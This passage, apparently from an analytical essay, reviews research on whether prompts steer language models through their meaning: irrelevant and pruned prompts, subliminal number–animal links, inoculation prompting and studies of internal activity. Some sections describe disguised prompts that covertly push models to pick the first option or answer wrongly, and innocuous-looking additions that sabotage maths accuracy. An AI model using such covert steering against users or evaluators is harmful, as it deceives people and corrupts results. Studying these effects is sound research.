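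The models were much more sensitive to the answer words than to the template. With the best instruction and 32 examples, making ALBERT answer "no" for "implies" and "yes" for "does not imply" lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct instruction with "cat" and "dog", though Webson and Pavlick point out that people would find the latter easier. This is evidence against the idea that these models follow instructions as people do, but it also shows that the usual meaning of "yes" and "no" affects how fast they learn.

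### What worked examples contribute

Webson and Pavlick also cite a 2022 experiment in which Min and colleagues put wrong labels on the worked examples in a prompt. Models did about as well as with correct labels. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help by showing what the inputs look like and which answers are possible. So even examples with wrong answers contain information about the task.

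Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to delete tokens from worked examples, and found a similar pattern in the gibberish that remained. Many of the pruned prompts kept the label words. Removing those words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and removing the whole answer part of each example, such as "Sentiment: great", lowered it much more.

Pruning raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on six classification tasks from 69.6 per cent with one complete example to 77.5 per cent after the search had deleted about half of the text. With four examples, the average rose from 72.0 to 81.3 per cent. Accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 74.0 to 93.1 per cent with four examples, while accuracy on film reviews rose only from 94.8 to 96.4. Part of the gain comes from selection, because the search tries many prompts on labelled data and keeps the best,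 whereas the complete examples were drawn at random. Promptbreeder, an evolutionary search that writes readable instructions, averaged 75.8 per cent, so incoherent text pruned from one example beat optimized English by less than two points.

Pruning can also leave the instruction intact. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, solved 81.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems when given a 15-word sentence telling it to work step by step. It solved 86.7 per cent with the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The five missing words carried almost none of the meaning, so these prompts are closer to abbreviated instructions than to irrelevant sentences.

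When Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary ones, every model performed near chance when given the complete examples. After pruning, a fair number of prompts did much better, especially with a 70-billion-parameter model, and some nearly matched prompts with sensible labels. This result is harder to explain, and Wang and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

### A search for irrelevant prompts

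Earlier researchers wrote their irrelevant sentences by hand. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for ones that work well, using only the outputs of the model they wanted to steer:

1. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 system prompts that are supposed to have nothing to do with the task.
2. A filter rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word. For maths, the list includes "equation", "number" and "calculate".
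3. The target model answers training questions with each prompt in place. The five prompts with the highest accuracy go back to the second model, which writes 24 variations on them.
4. After three rounds of variation, the best candidates compete on a separate set of questions, and the winner goes on to the test.

In one winning prompt for school maths, the model is an archivist who feeds each inquiry into a brazier until a single symbol survives the flames. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which cover maths, medicine, general science, murder mysteries and mixed exam questions. The chain-of-thought prompt is an instruction to reason step by step. The program PromptWizard optimizes a relevant instruction for each benchmark. The last column shows results from a search for one irrelevant prompt to use on all seven benchmarks.

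| Model | Chain of thought | PromptWizard | Irrelevant, one per benchmark | Irrelevant, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

On the largest model, prompts about scrolls and star charts beat instructions optimized for the task by five points, which seems to support the first premise strongly. But some of the benchmarks were small. Scores on the murder mysteries move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 test questions, too few to separate prompts that differ by a few points. The school maths test avoids this problem because it has more than a thousand questions, and on it Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0 per cent with the irrelevant prompt and 83.1 per cent with PromptWizard's.

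### What the irrelevant prompts imply

The prompts' irrelevance is much less clear. The prompt for the smallest Qwen on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, describes four figures marked A, B, C and D. Three cast broken shadows and one casts a solid shadow, and the model must give the letter of the figure with the solid shadow. The prompt doesn't mention science, but it describes a multiple-choice question fairly well. The archivist's prompt likewise implies that each question has a single answer and that the model should give it without commentary.

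This is partly by design, because Batorski and colleagues told the second model to make the prompts seem unrelated to the task while they "subtly induce a disciplined response style". For maths, they suggested mechanisms such as "no branching into alternatives". A filter for single words can't catch a metaphor, and neither can the paper's other check, which compared each prompt's average internal vector with that of a description of the task. By this measure, the irrelevant prompts were about as far from the task as random text about restoring a lighthouse lens. But such averages mostly reflect topic, and a story about four shadows has a different topic from a science exam even if both have the same structure.

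The prompt used for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven benchmarks contains almost no metaphor. It is an ordinary instruction to strip out "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and return only the option label or the value. This prompt produced the highest average in the comparison.

### Short replies and missing controls

An instruction of this kind could raise scores simply by keeping replies short. Batorski and colleagues limited every reply to 256 tokens, so a model that reasons step by step may run out of space before it states its answer, and the reply then presumably counts as wrong. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33 per cent of MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, which is surprisingly low for a model of that size from 2026. With an irrelevant prompt it solved 46 per cent. On OpenBookQA, a set of easy science questions that need little working,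 chain of thought scored 95.8 per cent and the irrelevant prompt 95.7. One would expect this pattern if the irrelevant prompts mainly kept replies short, but Batorski and colleagues do not test that explanation. They do note that the prompts are much shorter than PromptWizard's, but the explanation depends on the length of the replies.

The paper reports no scores without a prompt, so it is unknown how much the irrelevant text adds. It also doesn't report the accuracy of irrelevant prompts that no search had selected. In Shi and colleagues' test on GPT-2-large, irrelevant text had almost no effect unless a search had selected it. In this paper, the winning prompt was the best of roughly a hundred candidates, while there was only one candidate for each general-purpose prompt, such as the one for chain of thought. A fair comparison would use the best of a hundred plain instructions, such as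 "Answer briefly and end with the final answer", and a higher limit on the length of replies.

The transfer tests fit the idea that the prompts give instructions about the form of the answer. Batorski and colleagues took prompts found for OLMo-3-7B and tried them on other benchmarks. Prompts found on MATH500 scored 84.8 per cent on school maths, compared with 89.7 per cent for prompts found on school maths itself. Prompts from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, scored 14.2 per cent on school maths with the same model, and 0.1 per cent with the smallest Qwen. The MedQA prompts probably call for an option letter, as the printed prompts for other multiple-choice tests do, and the models probably scored low because they followed that instruction when the answer was a number.

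### Steering towards a chosen answer

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model pick the first option, answer wrongly or give a certain kind of number. They compared the best prompts they found with direct commands such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often each kind of prompt produced the intended behaviour in two of the models. The first two rows come from OpenBookQA and the others from school maths.

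| Goal | Llama-3.2-1B, direct | Llama-3.2-1B, disguised | Qwen3.5-27B, direct | Qwen3.5-27B, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 35.2% | 81.5% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Wrong answer | 57.8% | 54.9% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Even number | 66.5% | 68.6% | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Prime number | 13.8% | 15.0% | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Number below 10 | 22.7% | 30.6% | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The disguised prompts for the first option did remarkably well. The one printed in the paper describes a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud, and adds that when the model sees a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt." A person would take that as a hint to choose the first option. The prompt for wrong answers tells the model to choose the option that "feels like a mistake in the weave". The prompt for even numbers mentions doubling and a matched pair, and the one for primes describes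 an object that can't be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime.

All these prompts restate the goal as a metaphor, so they are rough paraphrases of the direct command. A message should still work when paraphrased, so when these prompts work, they are poor evidence that a model responds to text without regard to its content.

Direct commands were weaker than the disguised prompts at steering numbers in the two smallest models, by one to eight points. In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-27B they were stronger on all three kinds of number, by as much as 60 points in Qwen. The paper nevertheless says that direct commands are usually weaker. It also doesn't report how often an unsteered model gives an even or a prime answer. Many answers to school maths problems are even, so a rate of 69 per cent may involve no steering.

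### The same search with gibberish

In a further test, Batorski and colleagues had the second model write prompts made mostly of invented tokens, such as "zq!7-aa" and "tkkvra". The prompts still contained a little English. One meant to raise accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and an instruction to finish with only the option letter.

On a GPQA test of about 90 questions, both models were about as accurate with these prompts as with the readable irrelevant ones. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2 per cent against 54.4, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.3 against 31.9. But these prompts were much worse at making a model pick the first option. Qwen3.5-27B picked it 56.7 per cent of the time, against 99.7 with the readable prompts, and Llama picked it 38.2 per cent of the time, against 63.9.

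Batorski and colleagues conclude that structural constraints alone can change behaviour broadly, but that steering a model to a specific answer requires a coherent narrative. A simpler reading is that each prompt can produce the behaviour its intelligible part calls for. The English scraps call for a short reply and an option letter, which is enough to match the accuracy of a story about shadows. They don't indicate which letter to choose, so the preference for the first option mostly disappears without the story about the first breath. On this reading, the stories added little to accuracy and steered the model through their meaning.

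### A number that favours an animal

Research on subliminal learning, the effect behind Hu and colleagues' number sequences, offers a better candidate for steering without content. A model trained on numbers written by a model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues attribute this to token entanglement, a link between the probabilities of two unrelated tokens. A prompt that makes a model more likely to produce "owl" also makes it more likely to produce a certain number, and raising the probability of that number makes "owl" more likely.

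*It's Owl in the Numbers* describes a test that needs no training. The system prompt tells the model that it loves the number 087 and thinks about it all the time, and the user then asks the model for its favourite animal. The paper pairs 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. The Boeing 747 may partly explain the second pair, but 087 has no obvious connection with owls, and no paraphrase of "You love 087" would mention a bird.

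However, the famous pairs are the best cases from a large set. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested 18 animals with 1,110 numbers, measuring whether the numbers that become more probable when the model is prompted to love an animal also make that animal more probable. The average correlation was 0.11 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter version. It was slightly negative in two small Qwen models, which split a three-digit number into several tokens. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama and found that instruction tuning had created the link for owls, eagles and wolves, but that neither version had it for cats, dogs or elephants.

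Token entanglement may not explain subliminal learning either. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, the transfer does not need it and depends on a few tokens where models with different preferences would write different things. The number in a prompt still affects the answer, and Velmurugan showed that it does so through the model's internal state. He ran two prompts with different numbers and, halfway through the network, copied the vector at the answer position from the first run into the second. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the animals' scores then depended mostly on the number in the first prompt.

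So a readable prompt can shift an answer through something other than the prompt's content. But the shift depends on the model and the animal, and the correlations are too weak to suggest that ordinary instructions, which have much larger effects, work the same way.

### Any fixed phrase, after training

An irrelevant sentence in a prompt can have a large effect if training has tied a behaviour to it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a study published on an online forum, separates this effect from one that depends on the sentence's meaning. It examines inoculation prompting, a method for training a model on data that shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait. The training prompt openly asks for the unwanted trait. This puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait as a general habit, so the model should show less of it once the prompt is removed.

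For this to work selectively, the prompt has to name the unwanted trait. But a model can also learn to show everything it learned from the training data only when a fixed phrase is present, whatever that phrase says. The study calls this conditionalization. To tell the two effects apart, it trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," that did not produce the traits before training.

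In one of seven setups, the training answers were both French and playful. After training with an irrelevant phrase in front of every request, the model showed neither trait when tested without any phrase. A fixed request for playful answers also suppressed both the playfulness and the French. In several other setups, irrelevant prompts partly suppressed the unwanted trait. But when the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better to new kinds of request. Each plotted result comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

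The study's most useful test replaced the fixed request with thousands of rewordings. The models then usually recovered at least part of the wanted trait, and in most setups the unwanted trait came back too. Rewording should have made no difference if the request worked only through its meaning, so some of the original effect came from the exact wording, which can act like a password. The study cautions that rewording may also slow the inoculation itself, and it maintains that when the method works well, most of the effect comes from the prompt's content.

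A password of this kind works only because training paired it with a behaviour, and most prompts that people write were never paired with one. Webson and Pavlick may have created such a pairing, since they trained most of their models with the same sentence about soup stock in every example and then tested them with it. That can't fully explain their result, because GPT-3 also did as well with irrelevant sentences as with instructions, and they didn't change its parameters.

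## Whether ordinary prompts work in the same way

A remark about soup stock and a proper instruction could lead a model to the same answer through different internal processes, so equal scores can't establish the argument's third premise, that ordinary prompts work in the same way as meaningless ones. Two studies have compared these processes.

### Separate units for unnatural input

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared three kinds of prompt on the fact-retrieval test from the AutoPrompt experiments: hand-written phrases, such as "belongs to the continent of"; five-token strings from AutoPrompt; and soft prompts of five vectors. They tested two small base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. OPT-1.3b retrieved 28.8 per cent of the facts with the phrases, 46.1 per cent with the strings and 58.0 per cent with the soft prompts.

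They then recorded which units became active in the models' feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and seem to store facts. A unit counted as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20 per cent of the subjects inserted into the prompt. To compare two prompts, they divided the number of units active for both by the number active for at least one. If one prompt activates units 1 to 60 and another activates units 41 to 100, the overlap is 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. Average overlaps ranged from 33 to 66 per cent for prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 per cent for prompts of different kinds.

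Kervadec and colleagues also used Wikipedia text to find the tokens that most strongly activate the units typical of each kind of prompt. In OPT-350m, the units typical of hand-written phrases respond to words like "noticed" and "really", while those typical of AutoPrompt's strings respond to programming terms like "iterator". The units typical of soft prompts respond mostly to punctuation and scraps of code. The researchers conclude that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language, and suggest that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

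Only four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt's strings, so the evidence about typical units is limited. In OPT-1.3b, those four also respond to many ordinary words, such as "early" and "delay". The overlap between different kinds of prompt also tended to be higher in this model, so the differences between them may shrink as models grow.

A low overlap in activity may also reflect different words more than different processing. The hand-written phrases for a relation paraphrase one another, so they share words that AutoPrompt's strings lack. Within each kind of prompt, those with more similar embeddings had more similar activity, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.89. Ordinary English with some code in it would be a useful control.

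One result favours separate pathways. In OPT-1.3b, hand-written phrases that activated the same units tended to give the same answers (a correlation of 0.60). The correlation was only 0.13 between hand-written phrases and AutoPrompt's strings, so shared activity barely predicts whether a phrase and a string will give the same answer. But Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the units contribute to the answers.

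### Switching off the difference

Finding out whether such differences matter requires interfering with them, as Melamed and colleagues did in their 2025 study. They searched for unreadable twins on nine base models and eight instruction-tuned ones, none with more than 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a classifier to tell the twins from the originals by the model's activity at the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate even when limited to a few activations. The twins' rare tokens may cause some of the difference in activity. But similar classifiers did hardly better than chance at telling readable prompts from randomly generated ones, which is surprising if strange text is enough to produce distinctive activity.

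They then set the most distinctive activations to zero and measured the effect on the model's ten most probable next tokens. If these activations belonged to a pathway that only the twins need, removing them should have damaged the twins much more than the originals. In most layers, it damaged both about equally, and more than removing random activations did. The exceptions were mainly in the first and last layers of some models.

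Melamed and colleagues also converted each layer's output into a next-token distribution, as if that layer were the last. In instruction-tuned models, the distributions for a twin and its original are similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle layers and converge sharply near the end. In base models, they differ more from the start and also converge late. They had to converge by the final layer because the search selected twins for matching the original's output. The early similarity in the instruction-tuned models might come from a chat template, if one added the same tokens to the end of both prompts.

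In both studies, a model's activity differed between natural and optimized prompts. The studies conflict only over whether this difference amounts to a separate pathway, and both conclusions may be right for the prompts tested. Unlike AutoPrompt's strings, the twins are based on an original prompt and often keep words from it. Kervadec and colleagues found the sharpest contrast with soft prompts, which the later study left out.

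Neither study traced how an ordinary prompt produces its effect. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", one could look for the internal state that represents the number and replace it with the corresponding state from "Name three ways to aerate soil." If the model then listed three ways, and the same replacement also worked on the twin, which has "két" for "two", the two prompts would work through the same mechanism. But that mechanism would depend on the prompts' content, which would count against the second premise.

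### Illusions and adversarial images

An unreadable string can reveal some of the features a model responds to without showing that the model responds to nothing else. The Müller-Lyer illusion provides similarly limited evidence about sight. In the illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A common explanation is that the arrowheads act as depth cues, which are usually reliable. The illusion is good evidence about the cues that sight uses, but it doesn't show that sight never informs us about length.

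The comparison with visual illusions shows that we can't infer how ordinary prompts work from strange ones alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts work through their content. We can check our sight with a ruler and find that it is usually right, but what models usually do with prompts is still in dispute. An illusion is also a mistake, while a nonsensical twin of an ordinary prompt can produce a good account of star formation without the model making any mistake.

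Adversarial examples are a closer comparison. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. If each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image, and non-robust otherwise.

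To test whether classifiers learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each photograph, changed the photograph slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3 per cent of normal test photographs right, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training. In another version, all photographs from the same original class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would misclassify normal photographs. The new classifier still got 43.7 per cent right.

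The altered pictures therefore contained real patterns that help classify normal photographs. Unreadable prompts may likewise exploit patterns that a model uses in ordinary text, as "absolutely" seems to do. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones, which would be consistent with the twins' mixture of odd tokens and topic words.

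This explanation may not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues concede that some adversarial examples don't use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes these as bugs in one set of weights. An unreadable prompt that works only on the model it was optimized for might be a bug of this kind.

Nobody has run the closest equivalent of Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment on hard prompts. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* trained models on garbled instructions, but these kept many of the original words. An equivalent would need strings whose readable words describe one task while their odd tokens steer the model towards another, as Khashabi and colleagues' disguised soft prompts did with vectors. The tasks also differ, because a classifier only has to pick a label, whereas a good answer about aerating soil depends on several parts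 of the request and how they fit together.

### The same requirement in other words

Ordinary prompts can be tested directly against the definition of a message. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen instruction-tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They stated the requirement in different ways and counted the words in each answer. The table gives the averages for eleven of the models and leaves out two Gemini models, whose saved outputs almost never met the requirement.

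| Wording (N is the number) | Exactly N words | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |

The number in the prompt clearly matters with the plain wording. Each target was equally common, so a model that ignored the number and always wrote eight words would be right 25 per cent of the time, with an average error of 2.25 words. The last wording does little better than that on exact answers and worse on average error, so these averages alone don't show that the models were following the number with that wording.

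Ambiguity can't explain all of the variation. Five people all took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, yet it lowered success by 12.2 points compared with the plain wording. Negative words aren't the only cause either. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" has no negative words, but it scored 36.7 per cent on nine of the models, against 54.9 per cent for the plain wording. When models had to reply in a strict data format, the wording with "avoid" did best, though no wording scored above 21 per cent.

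Ordinary instructions therefore fail a strict paraphrase test, even on recent models. But exact word counts are an unusually sensitive task, because one extra word makes an answer wrong. When Zhan and colleagues accepted any length from 8 to 12 words, six of the models succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time with the plain wording and 80.6 per cent with "avoid", so most of the requirement's effect remained when the wording changed.

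### Negation

Adding "not" to a prompt reverses its meaning but changes few of its words, so it should distinguish models that use what a prompt states from models that react to keywords. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models repeated the answer to the question without "not", here "Madrid". Failure rates this high are evidence that models often react to keywords, even though people rarely ask such questions and a listener might take the "not" for a slip.

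Negation can affect a model even when the model still answers wrongly. A model might give "Madrid" nine times the probability of "Paris" for the ordinary question and only twice the probability for the negated one. It would still answer "Madrid" to the negated question, although "not" had greatly reduced the ratio. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measures such shifts as well as accuracy. Most of the models it tested were almost perfect on positive prompts and all did significantly worse on negated ones, but negation consistently changed the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a "do not" instruction from complying with it. Its evidence for understanding is that such instructions partly suppress what they forbid.

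How well a model handles negation also depends on its training. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested a robot controller that had been fine-tuned only on positive instructions. It correctly carried out 229 of 250 positive instructions, but only 31 of 250 negated ones, such as "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife." After training with a method designed for negation, it correctly carried out 222 of the negated instructions and 227 of the positive ones.

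### Optimizers that write advice

If content had little effect, an optimizer that can only write sensible instructions shouldn't gain much by adding relevant advice. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer of this kind:

1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples, and record the model's working, its answers and any feedback, such as error messages.
2. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the mistakes and rewrites the prompt.
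3. Try the new prompt on the same examples, and keep it if the score improves.
4. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example, and repeat.

In one task, a model searches for documents, reads a summary of the first results and writes a second search query. The starting prompt tells it to write a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. A person doing the job could use the same advice.

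On Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's parameters, reached 48.9 per cent and needed several times as many trial runs, though it did better than GEPA on one set of competition maths problems. On GPT-4.1 Mini, also instruction-tuned, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent. The prompts GEPA produced for Qwen3-8B scored 62.0 per cent on GPT-4.1 Mini, more than any rival optimizer scored when run directly on that model.

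Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare readable prompts with soft prompts or unreadable strings, so these results don't show that readable prompts are best. They also didn't try irrelevant text of the same length, which matters given Batorski and colleagues' results with scrolls and star charts. Still, it would be odd for good advice to help so much, and to keep helping on another company's model, if its content made no difference.

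The same method can make a prompt worse. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmless additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition maths problems. The resulting prompt kept the task and answer format but added that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. Irrelevant content can have a large effect on a capable model, in this case by disrupting how it processed a relevant instruction.

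### Content as a condition

Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success mainly to its design and to recent improvements in how well models follow instructions and reflect on their own output. A defender of the conditioning view can accept this explanation. Instruction tuning rewards answers that fit the content of a request, so that content becomes a strong condition on the output. Readable prompts would then work better because training tied good answers to their content, much as it can tie a behaviour to a fixed phrase about Venus.

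Earlier results partly support the reply. Shi and colleagues' prompts worked on GPT-2-large, a base model, without stating the task, whereas the instruction-tuned T0++ did best on average with proper instructions.

However, base models do use the content of the material they work on. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 71 and 87 per cent of easy maths problems in plain English after eight worked examples. Solving such problems requires working out which number belongs to what, so loose associations between words would rarely be enough. Pretraining teaches some of this skill, because predicting the next word of a solution requires using the facts in the problem. Instruction tuning then trains models to treat requests as instructions to follow, a status that requests lack in a base model.

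These findings suggest that the two views are compatible. On this view, a message is a kind of condition that works through its content, and training determines how much of a prompt's effect comes from its content. The same prompt can therefore work mostly as a message for one model and mostly as a cue for another.

One can put a rough number on the share. Write several prompts for each of several meanings, and measure some property of the output, such as its average length. Statisticians split the variation between the prompts into two parts:

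total variance = variance between meanings + average variance within a meaning

Suppose two wordings of a request for eight words produce answers of 8 and 10 words on average, and two wordings of a request for twelve words produce 12 and 14. The averages for the two meanings are 9 and 13, so the variance between meanings is 4. The variance within each meaning is 1, so meaning accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance. If the prompt were a password, nearly all the variance would lie within meanings, because every paraphrase would fail. The share depends on which meanings and wordings the tester picks, so it is useful mainly for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

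The strongest objection is that this makes it too easy for a prompt to count as a message. Outputs can vary with a prompt's meaning even if the model never works that meaning out. Training on thousands of paraphrases might produce something like a guard with a very long list of passwords, sorted by their meaning in English. The guard would score close to 100 per cent on the measure above without understanding any of the passwords. Calling content a condition would then describe which inputs go with which outputs, but leave out whether the model recovers the meaning, which was supposed to distinguish a message.

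Yoon and colleagues' account of negation gives the objection some force. They report that when models handle "not" successfully, certain attention heads and feed-forward units suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris" when the answer is a city. They contrast this with accounts of human negation, in which people use information about the original answer to help work out what to exclude. A model could therefore use a shortcut to respond correctly to a change in meaning.

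A list of passwords can't cover new combinations, though, and GEPA's advice about second searches was new to the models that used it. Someone who follows unfamiliar advice correctly has normally understood it, which is a reason to think that instruction-tuned models recover at least some of a prompt's content. But this evidence is behavioural, and the reconciling view also requires internal evidence, for example that a single state represents "two" across many unfamiliar wordings and that changing this state changes the answer in all of them.
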